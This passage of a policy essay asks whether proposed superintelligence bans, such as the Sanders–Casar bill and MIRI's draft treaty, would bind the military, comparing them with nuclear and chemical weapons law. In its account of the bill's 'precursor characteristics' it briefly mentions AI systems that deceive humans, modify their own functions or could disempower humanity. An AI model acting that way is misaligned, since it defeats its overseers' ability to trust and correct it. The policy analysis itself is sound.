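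| Any weapons offence that results in a death | Life, and a fine of up to $2 million |

Congress added separate penalties for nuclear weapons in 2004. Their minimum sentence is longer than the 20-year maximum in the Sanders bill on superintelligence.

No private party is known to have built a nuclear weapon. The law is only part of the reason, because fissile material is also extremely difficult to make and a secret plant would be hard to hide. The law restricts who may have nuclear weapons, but it did not limit how many the government built. That approach is useful if the main fear is a private bomb. It would be less useful against a superintelligent system that its own builders could not control, since a government laboratory might lose control of it just as a company might.

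### Private companies at government plants

The government has always used contractors to help build its nuclear weapons. The 1946 Act allowed the Commission to hire them to produce fissionable material in Commission-owned plants, and current law still does. A contractor needs permission to subcontract any of the work. It must report on its activities, let government employees inspect them, and follow government safety and security rules. The 1946 Act also barred contractors from giving staff access to restricted data until the FBI had investigated each person's character, associations and loyalty. Staff with access to weapons data still need security clearances.

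The Pantex Plant near Amarillo, Texas, is a current example. Jill Hruby, then head of the Energy Department's warhead agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, said the plant had for over four decades been the country's primary centre for assembling and dismantling nuclear weapons, GovCon Wire reported. Workers there also make high-explosive components, extend the lives of old warheads and store plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons.

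A private company, PanTeXas Deterrence, manages all of this. Its contract runs from November 2024 to October 2029, according to the Department of Energy's *Pantex Plant*. The company is a joint venture led by a subsidiary of BWX Technologies, a nuclear manufacturer. Pantex lists the other partners as the engineering company Fluor, the security contractor SOC and the Texas A&M University System. The government owns the plant, the plutonium and the warheads, and pays PanTeXas to run the site. PanTeXas cannot sell a warhead to anyone else. If it loses the contract, the weapons stay at Pantex and another operator takes over.

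BWX Technologies also makes equipment for civilian nuclear power. Each site has its own owner, licence and rules, so the law can let the company do both military and civilian work without classifying the company itself as one or the other. The Pentagon struggles to make that classification for its list of Chinese military companies.

The separation also binds the government. The U.S. Code prohibits anyone, including federal agencies, from using "for nuclear explosive purposes" any plutonium or enriched uranium produced in a licensed civilian facility. The rule does not cover tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of warheads, because the Act does not list it as a special nuclear material. The government makes tritium for its warheads at Watts Bar, a licensed civilian power station in Tennessee that also supplies electricity to the public.

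### The narrower exemption for chemical weapons

Section 229 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. Federal agencies and people they authorise, including soldiers, may keep, transfer or receive such a weapon only "pending destruction of the weapon". The exemption does not cover developing, producing or using one. Congress passed the law in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, so little remains for the exemption to cover.

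An AI law with the same exemption would let the government hold an illegally built superintelligent system only until officials deleted it, and would not let the military order a new one.

Chemical weapons law is also a closer analogy for AI in one respect, because many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. The definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone. A water company can therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but a private individual would have difficulty showing that the same amount was for a permitted purpose.

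A prosecutor can use the quantity of nuclear material as some evidence of purpose. An inspector can use the amount of computation to estimate how capable a general-purpose AI model may be, but it is little help in determining whether the buyer is a bank or an army.

### What a frontier model lacks

Nuclear law can separate private parties from the state because a warhead is a distinct product, its material can be counted, it has one lawful customer, and inspectors can visit civilian reactors without entering a weapons plant. All of these conditions are weaker for frontier AI.

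The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" is use as a weapon or development of one. This test is easy to apply because a nuclear weapon is a distinct product. A warhead has no civilian use, and a power reactor cannot serve as a bomb. The test has no clear result for Gemini or ChatGPT, whose military and commercial versions very probably share base models. Most of the Pentagon's known users do office work with them, so even the military version may not have a military principal purpose.

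A ban could avoid this problem by defining superintelligence by what a system can do, whatever its purpose, so that nobody could lawfully sell a civilian version. But a developer may not know exactly what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. Later fine-tuning could also turn a lawful model into a forbidden one, whereas running a power reactor for longer does not turn it into a warhead.

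Under the 1946 Act, the president decided each year how much fissionable material the Commission would produce, and the Commission could give researchers only amounts too small for a weapon. Officials could track this material because a kilogram of plutonium sent to one laboratory was no longer at another. A developer that gives a ministry its model's weights, however, still has its own copy unless it deletes it, and inspectors would find it very hard to prove that no other copy exists.

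Chips are easier to count, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on them much as nuclear law relies on uranium. Counting chips could expose a large secret training run, which needs tens of thousands of them, but it would do little to find a copy of a finished model, since eight chips can run one the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Nuclear law also tries to control things that people can copy. Anyone who acquires restricted data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. A legislature could put the weights of a superintelligent model in the same category, but the record with nuclear secrets is mixed. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and gave up after a newspaper printed similar information. The leak did limited damage because a reader would still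 have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a way to build the bomb. Someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it.

The government is the only lawful buyer of nuclear warheads, but this restriction doesn't deprive companies of civilian sales. The government has always paid the whole cost, and a contractor like PanTeXas needs no other buyer. Frontier AI developers depend on civilian customers and investors, and the Pentagon's publicly disclosed payments to them are tiny in comparison. If the military became the only lawful buyer of the most capable models, it would have to replace that money. Companies would also press the government to let them sell weaker versions to the public, and those might come from the same base model.

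Nobody may own or operate a reactor in the United States without a licence, and the regulator can inspect a power station without learning how a warhead works. Separating civilian from military inspection would be harder for AI, because inspectors who examined a developer's commercial base model might also learn what the military version could do and where it was weak. The defence ministry would therefore have a reason to keep them out of the commercial laboratory as well as the secret data centre.

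### Moving frontier training into government facilities

A government that lacked this separation could create it, much as Congress did in 1946. A law modelled on that year's Atomic Energy Act would forbid everyone except one agency from training a model above a set size. The agency would own the data centre and the weights. Engineers from OpenAI or Google could train the model there under contract, after security checks, but their employers would be in much the same position as PanTeXas, with no right to a copy.

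This arrangement answers several of the objections. Inspectors who found a large private training run would not need to determine its purpose, because every such run outside the agency's sites would be illegal. The government would be the only customer, and it could keep the weights on an isolated network, where outsiders could not distil the model. The weights would still fit on a single drive, so protecting them would depend on the agency's staff and security. Engineers would also take what they had learned back to their companies, unless the law restricted that knowledge too.

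Starting such a project would be harder than it was in 1946, when the government already owned the plants that had made the bomb. Companies held 80% of the computing performance in the data Pilz and colleagues gathered in 2025. The government could build its own data centres, or buy existing ones and compensate the owners as the 1946 Act did. Buying whole developers would cost far more. Anthropic alone was worth almost $2 trillion when it listed in November 2026, about twice the Pentagon's yearly budget. A ban on private training might cost the state much less, but it would destroy much of the developers' value, and investors would sue.

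Several proposals for a state project differ on whether companies should keep their own projects. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed that only one international facility in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI, with member states forbidding all other such work. This proposal is the closest to the 1946 model, although it would exempt a group of states rather than one country's military.

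Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Despite the name, the Commission recommended long-term contracts for leading AI and cloud companies and did not ask Congress to take over their work. These contracts would give the developers more money and leave their commercial models on the market, so they would not create the separation that makes nuclear law work.

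In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to build an AI platform for scientific research, the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order did not forbid companies to train any AI models. The department, which owns Pantex, has decades of experience with contractors at secret sites.

One of critics' two main objections to a state project appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rivals would notice an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence and might sabotage it before it succeeded. The warning applies most strongly to a project that races for military dominance. A project under an international agreement might alarm rivals less, but only if they could inspect it, and a military exemption would usually prevent inspection.

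Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, were more worried about power at home. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they tentatively concluded that merging the Western efforts would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. The dispute over Claude supports their concern. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it owned the model. If a government agency had owned the weights, the company's two limits would not have bound anyone, although individual engineers could still have resigned.

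The effect on commercial products would depend on how the law treated models below the limit. If it restricted only new training runs above a set size, companies could keep selling their existing models and improve them by fine-tuning. DeepSeek's July update to V4-Flash suggests that these gains could be large. The legislature would then have to limit fine-tuning too or accept that commercial models might slowly approach the forbidden level. Either way, the state would own the most capable model, and customers could no longer expect each new generation of ChatGPT or Claude to come from a larger training run.

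The agency could also license weaker versions of its own model to companies, as the 1954 Act let reactor operators use government-owned uranium. Civilian and military products would then share a base again, and the state would own it. For a decision of this kind, the 1946 Act required the Commission to report to the president on the likely social, political, economic and international effects before licensing any civilian use of atomic energy. The president passed the report to Congress, and the Commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. Developers now release major models every few months, so a model subject to the same procedure might be out of date before it was licensed.

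## Proposed bans on superintelligence and whom they bind

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 named the one agency that could still make nuclear weapons. Most recent proposals on superintelligence are less explicit about what the state may do. Four of them differ widely: a public statement from October 2025, the Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress, the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and an accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. Of the four, only the MIRI draft both treats state projects as a threat and describes how inspectors would look for them.

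### A public statement and a White House accord

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the statement calls for the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The quoted wording names neither companies nor governments, so read literally, it covers a defence ministry as much as OpenAI.

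A statute has to settle questions that a statement of principle can leave open, such as who decides that scientists agree and who may build the system once they do. If only governments were allowed to build it, the prohibition would end in a state monopoly.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives light duties to a clearly identified group. Trump signed it with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments bans a model or limits what the Pentagon may order.

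The full title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, may sound more ambitious than the accord is. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that American documents would now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as promising in the same speech to "only encourage superintelligence".

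### What the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid

The bill's full text was not yet public when Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. His office has since published it. Sanders introduced the bill as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced a House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

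The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. The first summary from Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release for the introduced bill, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system that could destroy or disempower humanity would also count, regardless of its other abilities.

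Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would forbid deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, as well as developing it. A company that had built such a system therefore could not transfer it to an army, even if the army could lawfully own it.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written safety rules. The pause would affect models that companies are building now. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, is close to the threshold. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI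 and jail violators*).

The bill would also ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The weapons criterion could put the bill in conflict with government work long before anyone builds superintelligence. American nuclear weapons laboratories already use OpenAI's models, and a model that was good at helping them design nuclear weapons might be illegal.

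Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats then won both chambers in November. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. If it passed, Trump would very probably veto it, given his speech at the United Nations.

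### Whether "no person or entity" includes the Pentagon

The summary and press release from Sanders's office apply the ban to any "person or entity" and do not mention the armed forces. Although the phrase covers everyone in ordinary English, American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government unless something in the law shows that Congress meant it to.

The presumption has a statutory basis in the Dictionary Act, which defines common words for all federal laws. Its definition of "person" lists individuals, corporations, partnerships and similar bodies, but not government agencies. The Supreme Court has applied the presumption to both the duties a law imposes and the rights it grants.

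The False Claims Act makes "any person" who submits a false claim to the federal government liable for damages. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), Jonathan Stevens sued his former employer, a Vermont state agency, under the Act, alleging that it had overstated its employees' working hours to get more federal money. The Supreme Court held that a state was not a "person" that a private citizen could sue under the Act, partly because the Act's damages were essentially punitive and courts presume that Congress does not mean to impose punitive damages on governments.

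*Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019) concerned the right of a "person", under a 2011 law, to ask the patent office to reconsider a patent it has already granted. The company Return Mail accused the Postal Service of using its patented method for handling undeliverable post, and the Postal Service persuaded the patent office to cancel the relevant claims. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the Postal Service could not use the procedure, because a federal agency is not a "person" under that law. The majority accepted that a law's wording or context can overcome the presumption that "person" excludes the government, but found nothing clear enough in the patent laws to do so.

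In an older case, *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a ban on wiretapping applied to federal agents. The agents had tapped telephone calls to catch liquor smugglers, although the Communications Act said that "no person" could intercept and disclose such messages without permission. The Court explained that the presumption mainly protects the government's established powers and prevents absurd results, and that general words in a law meant to prevent "injury and wrong" can bind the government.

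Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill could rely on *Nardone*, since the bill's purpose is to prevent a catastrophe that would be just as bad if a ministry caused it. Casar said he wanted to ensure that "no one, anywhere" builds AI too powerful to control. The Pentagon would reply that developing weapons is one of the oldest powers of government and that the presumption protects such powers.

The word "entity" helps the supporters. The Dictionary Act does not define it, the Supreme Court does not appear to have created a similar presumption for it, and lawyers routinely speak of "governmental entities". If "person" already covers every company, "entity" must add something, and a government agency would obviously fit. But a judge could also read it as covering private bodies that do not fit neatly into the usual list, such as trusts.

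Material from Sen. Blackburn's office on another AI bill shows how legislators can be clearer. It defines a covered entity as any person, company "or other entity" working on AI, "including federal agencies". That addition would be unnecessary if "entity" alone clearly included agencies. By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 says only that no "person" may deploy a covered system without complying with a testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Under the presumption that "person" excludes the government, that wording probably leaves the Pentagon out.

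If the Sanders–Casar text defines its terms to include federal agencies, the ban clearly binds the Pentagon. If it says only "person or entity," the word "entity" makes it more likely that the ban binds the Pentagon, but considerable doubt remains. Judges have also deferred heavily to the Pentagon on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion. Congress could remove the doubt in a few words, as it did when it defined "person" in the Atomic Energy Act.

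Even if the ban did not bind the Pentagon, it would still bind the Pentagon's suppliers, because OpenAI remains a "person" when it signs a military contract. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had hired an advertising company to send recruiting text messages, and some went to people who had not agreed to receive them. The law against such messages did not apply to the Navy, but the Supreme Court held that the company did not share the government's full immunity and let a recipient's lawsuit continue.

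A company that trained superintelligence on the Pentagon's orders would have a better defence than that advertiser, which had allegedly ignored the Navy's instructions. But it would be relying on a lawful order to do what a criminal statute forbids, and few boards would risk their company on that argument. Unclear wording could therefore create a narrow, unintended exemption under which the Pentagon could build superintelligence with its own employees and machines, but its contractors would hesitate to help.

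### Penalties for companies and penalties for officials

The bill sets a maximum prison term of 20 years, which Sanders's office likens to nuclear penalties. That is shorter than the minimum term for making an atomic weapon but twice the maximum for running a reactor without a licence.

The bill is stricter in one respect than the nuclear weapons ban, which applies to people who act "knowingly". According to Tom's Guide, the bill's 20-year penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the bill recklessly, which usually means ignoring a serious risk they know about. The lower standard suits a technology whose results are hard to predict. A chief executive who went ahead despite warnings from the company's researchers could face prosecution even without intending to build superintelligence. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI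 industry.

Companies would face what the bill's summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. These penalties would threaten investors in a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars much more than a prison sentence for its executives would.

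None of these corporate penalties would work against the Pentagon, because a court cannot dissolve the armed forces. In *Stevens* the Court treated punitive damages as a sign that Congress had not meant to include governments, and a Pentagon lawyer could make the same argument about a corporate death penalty. The 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, would also support that argument, because it says the bill is meant to stop "AI oligarchs" and hold frontier laboratories to their own promises.

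The Justice Department could in principle prosecute individual officials, but it answers to the same president as the Pentagon. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence is supposed to supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, but if the defence secretary refused to hand one over, the president would settle the dispute. A law meant to restrain the military would need a check from outside the executive branch, such as an express ban on spending on such a project, which Congress could enforce through the budget.

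### Limits that apply to every training run

The question of who counts as a person largely doesn't arise under the MIRI draft, because its limits apply to training runs and chips. Scher and colleagues write that halting the race would require coordination covering "all relevant companies and governments". Their account of how the agreement would work contains no exemption for armed forces. They see a secret state project in a member country and development in countries that have not joined as the two main ways the agreement might fail.

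The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP, and allows no more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. The training limit is low by current standards. Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is this low because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Governments could change the numbers during negotiations or later.

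A limit on computation also becomes weaker over time as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today exceeds the 10²⁴ limit by a factor of 500. At that rate, it could be matched within the limit in less than six years, since six years would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 3⁶, or 729.

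The draft therefore also restricts research. Countries would forbid work on better general-purpose training methods and on anything that would make the agreement harder to verify. They would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. According to the paper, this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the necessary skills. Checking would be much harder inside a secret military laboratory, where security law already forbids staff to tell outsiders about their work.

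Under the draft, an army could keep running existing models, including DeepSeek's and any version of ChatGPT the Pentagon already had, and could keep a small cluster outside monitored sites. It is less clear whether the draft's exception for safe, application-specific systems would cover an autonomous weapon.

If the rule on larger clusters has no exception for militaries, the Pentagon would have to open the computers behind its classified networks to inspectors or move the work to monitored sites. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for inspections. They admit that verification might leak sensitive information.

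This is the draft's greatest political weakness, because the United States and China would lead the coalition and verify each other's compliance. The Pentagon would have to let a body that included China learn where its chips were and what kind of work they were doing. Countries have accepted inspections of weapons sites under arms control treaties, but those inspectors counted missiles and did not need to know what a computer was calculating. A government might well accept such an agreement for companies but refuse it for its armed forces.

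### One training run under three kinds of rule

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the MIRI limit and 50 times the pause threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. On 200,000 chips, the number in Colossus in March 2025, the run would take about ten weeks if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the computation would cost about $700 million.

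The company then fine-tunes the model for an army, using 1% as much computation:

1% × (5 × 10²⁶) = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the same price, this second step costs about $7 million. It is still five times the MIRI limit.

Suppose three countries have different laws. The first bans companies from training a model this large but exempts the defence ministry. The second bans everyone from training one unless it is exclusively for military purposes, a test much like the one in the EU AI Act. The third applies the MIRI limit to everyone. The table shows whether the original training run is legal, depending on who pays, who owns the weights and who may buy the model.

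| Arrangement | Rule by actor | Rule by purpose | Rule by activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays, owns the weights and sells to everyone, including the army | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Ministry pays, but the company keeps the weights and also sells to civilians | Legal only if contractors are exempt | Illegal | Illegal |
| Company pays and owns the weights, but sells only to the army | Legal only if the exemption covers work without a contract | Legal | Illegal |
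| Ministry pays and owns the weights, company staff do the training, and only the army may use the model | Legal only if contractors are exempt | Legal | Illegal |
| Ministry staff train the model on government machines for the army alone | Legal | Legal | Illegal |

The source of the money matters most under the first law, because a payment may turn a company into a military contractor. But payment is a poor test, because a ministry could pay the $7 million for fine-tuning while investors paid the $700 million for the original run, and the company could describe the whole project as defence work. To prevent this, the law would have to require the ministry to pay for all or most of the training, which would cost far more than the Pentagon is known to have committed to OpenAI.

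Whether the second law bans a model depends on who may buy it. A company could avoid the ban by promising to sell only to the army, even if it had funded the model itself. But that promise is easy to change after training. If a new government released the model to civilian agencies, or the company argued that the restriction was no longer needed, the law could forbid the new use but could not undo the training. That may be acceptable if the aim is to prevent civilian misuse, but not if it is to prevent superintelligence from existing.

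Under the first two laws, ownership of the weights matters mostly after training. A company that kept a copy could use the model internally to write software or design its next commercial product, without selling access. Its competitors could not lawfully build anything similar. To prevent this advantage, the ministry would have to own every copy and the law would have to ban the company from using the model for its own work.

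The third law produces the same result in every case because it does not depend on funding, ownership or customers. Inspectors would need to establish only how much computation the run used, which is still difficult but would not require reading a classified contract.

If the original model is legal, for example because the company trained it before the law took effect, the first law would allow the army to fine-tune it. A contractor could also do so if the exemption covered contractors. The second law would allow anyone to fine-tune it as long as the new version was only for the army. The third would prohibit fine-tuning at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The army would have to reduce its fine-tuning to 0.2% of the original computation to stay within the limit, and to 0.002% to avoid needing approval.

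These percentages assume that the law measures the fine-tuning separately. Scher and colleagues define their limit in terms of "total training FLOP". If that total includes the original run, the army could not fine-tune the model at all, because the original run is already 500 times the limit. If the total excludes the original run, the army could divide its fine-tuning into several smaller runs and seek approval for each. A legislature that adopted the MIRI limit would have to specify how to count successive runs.

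Enforcement would be practical for a fine-tuning run this large. The run would take about 25 years on 16 H100s, and finishing it in a month would take about 4,800. A cluster of that size costs about $150 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, so an army could afford it but would have trouble hiding it from a system that tracked chips from the factory.

### The objection that a ban would create a government monopoly

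Sanders argues that the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". A ban that stopped only those companies would leave superintelligence to officials who already command armies and police. Hadshar and Davidson object that a single Western AI project would concentrate too much power. The same objection applies to such a ban, because nobody outside the government could lawfully build a competing system.

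Under a government monopoly, the same official could decide how capable the system should be, what it was for and who learned of its existence. In a democracy, elections and courts would still restrain that official, though less effectively if most of the evidence were classified. In China, elections and courts would not restrain the official at all.

Scher and colleagues consider a version of this objection to their own plan, which would give governments new powers to track chips and researchers. They reply that the current course is much more dangerous. A private company, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and one to ten people might control it. Stopping the work would give countries time to create better institutions.

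That is a good defense of a ban that binds everyone, but not of one that exempts the military. A ban with that exemption would give the government the surveillance powers that worry the critics and let it build the system those powers were supposed to prevent.

A ban that binds everyone is therefore the most direct answer to the objection, but it depends on other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Trump's view is even less favourable to a general ban. According to Roll Call, he said in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes that will want his own military exempt,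 and will assume that his rivals want exemptions for theirs.

The other reply is to let the state continue, but under supervision. Scher and colleagues suggest that their restrictions could eventually be lifted if there were a cautious, globally monitored development project, evidence that researchers had solved the problem of controlling such systems, and safeguards against misuse. Such a project resembles the single international facility that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed. Several governments could monitor the work, and no single government would own the result.

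A national version is easier to imagine. Congress could authorise one agency to do the research, require a separate vote before any large training run, and give independent inspectors the power to stop it. These checks would reduce the risk that a few officials used the system for themselves, but they would do little to reassure China, which would see an American project with American inspectors and might respond by starting its own.

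Foreign inspectors could provide that reassurance, but only if they end the secrecy that an army wants an exemption to give it. A supervised exemption may therefore suit a civilian research agency better than a defence ministry.
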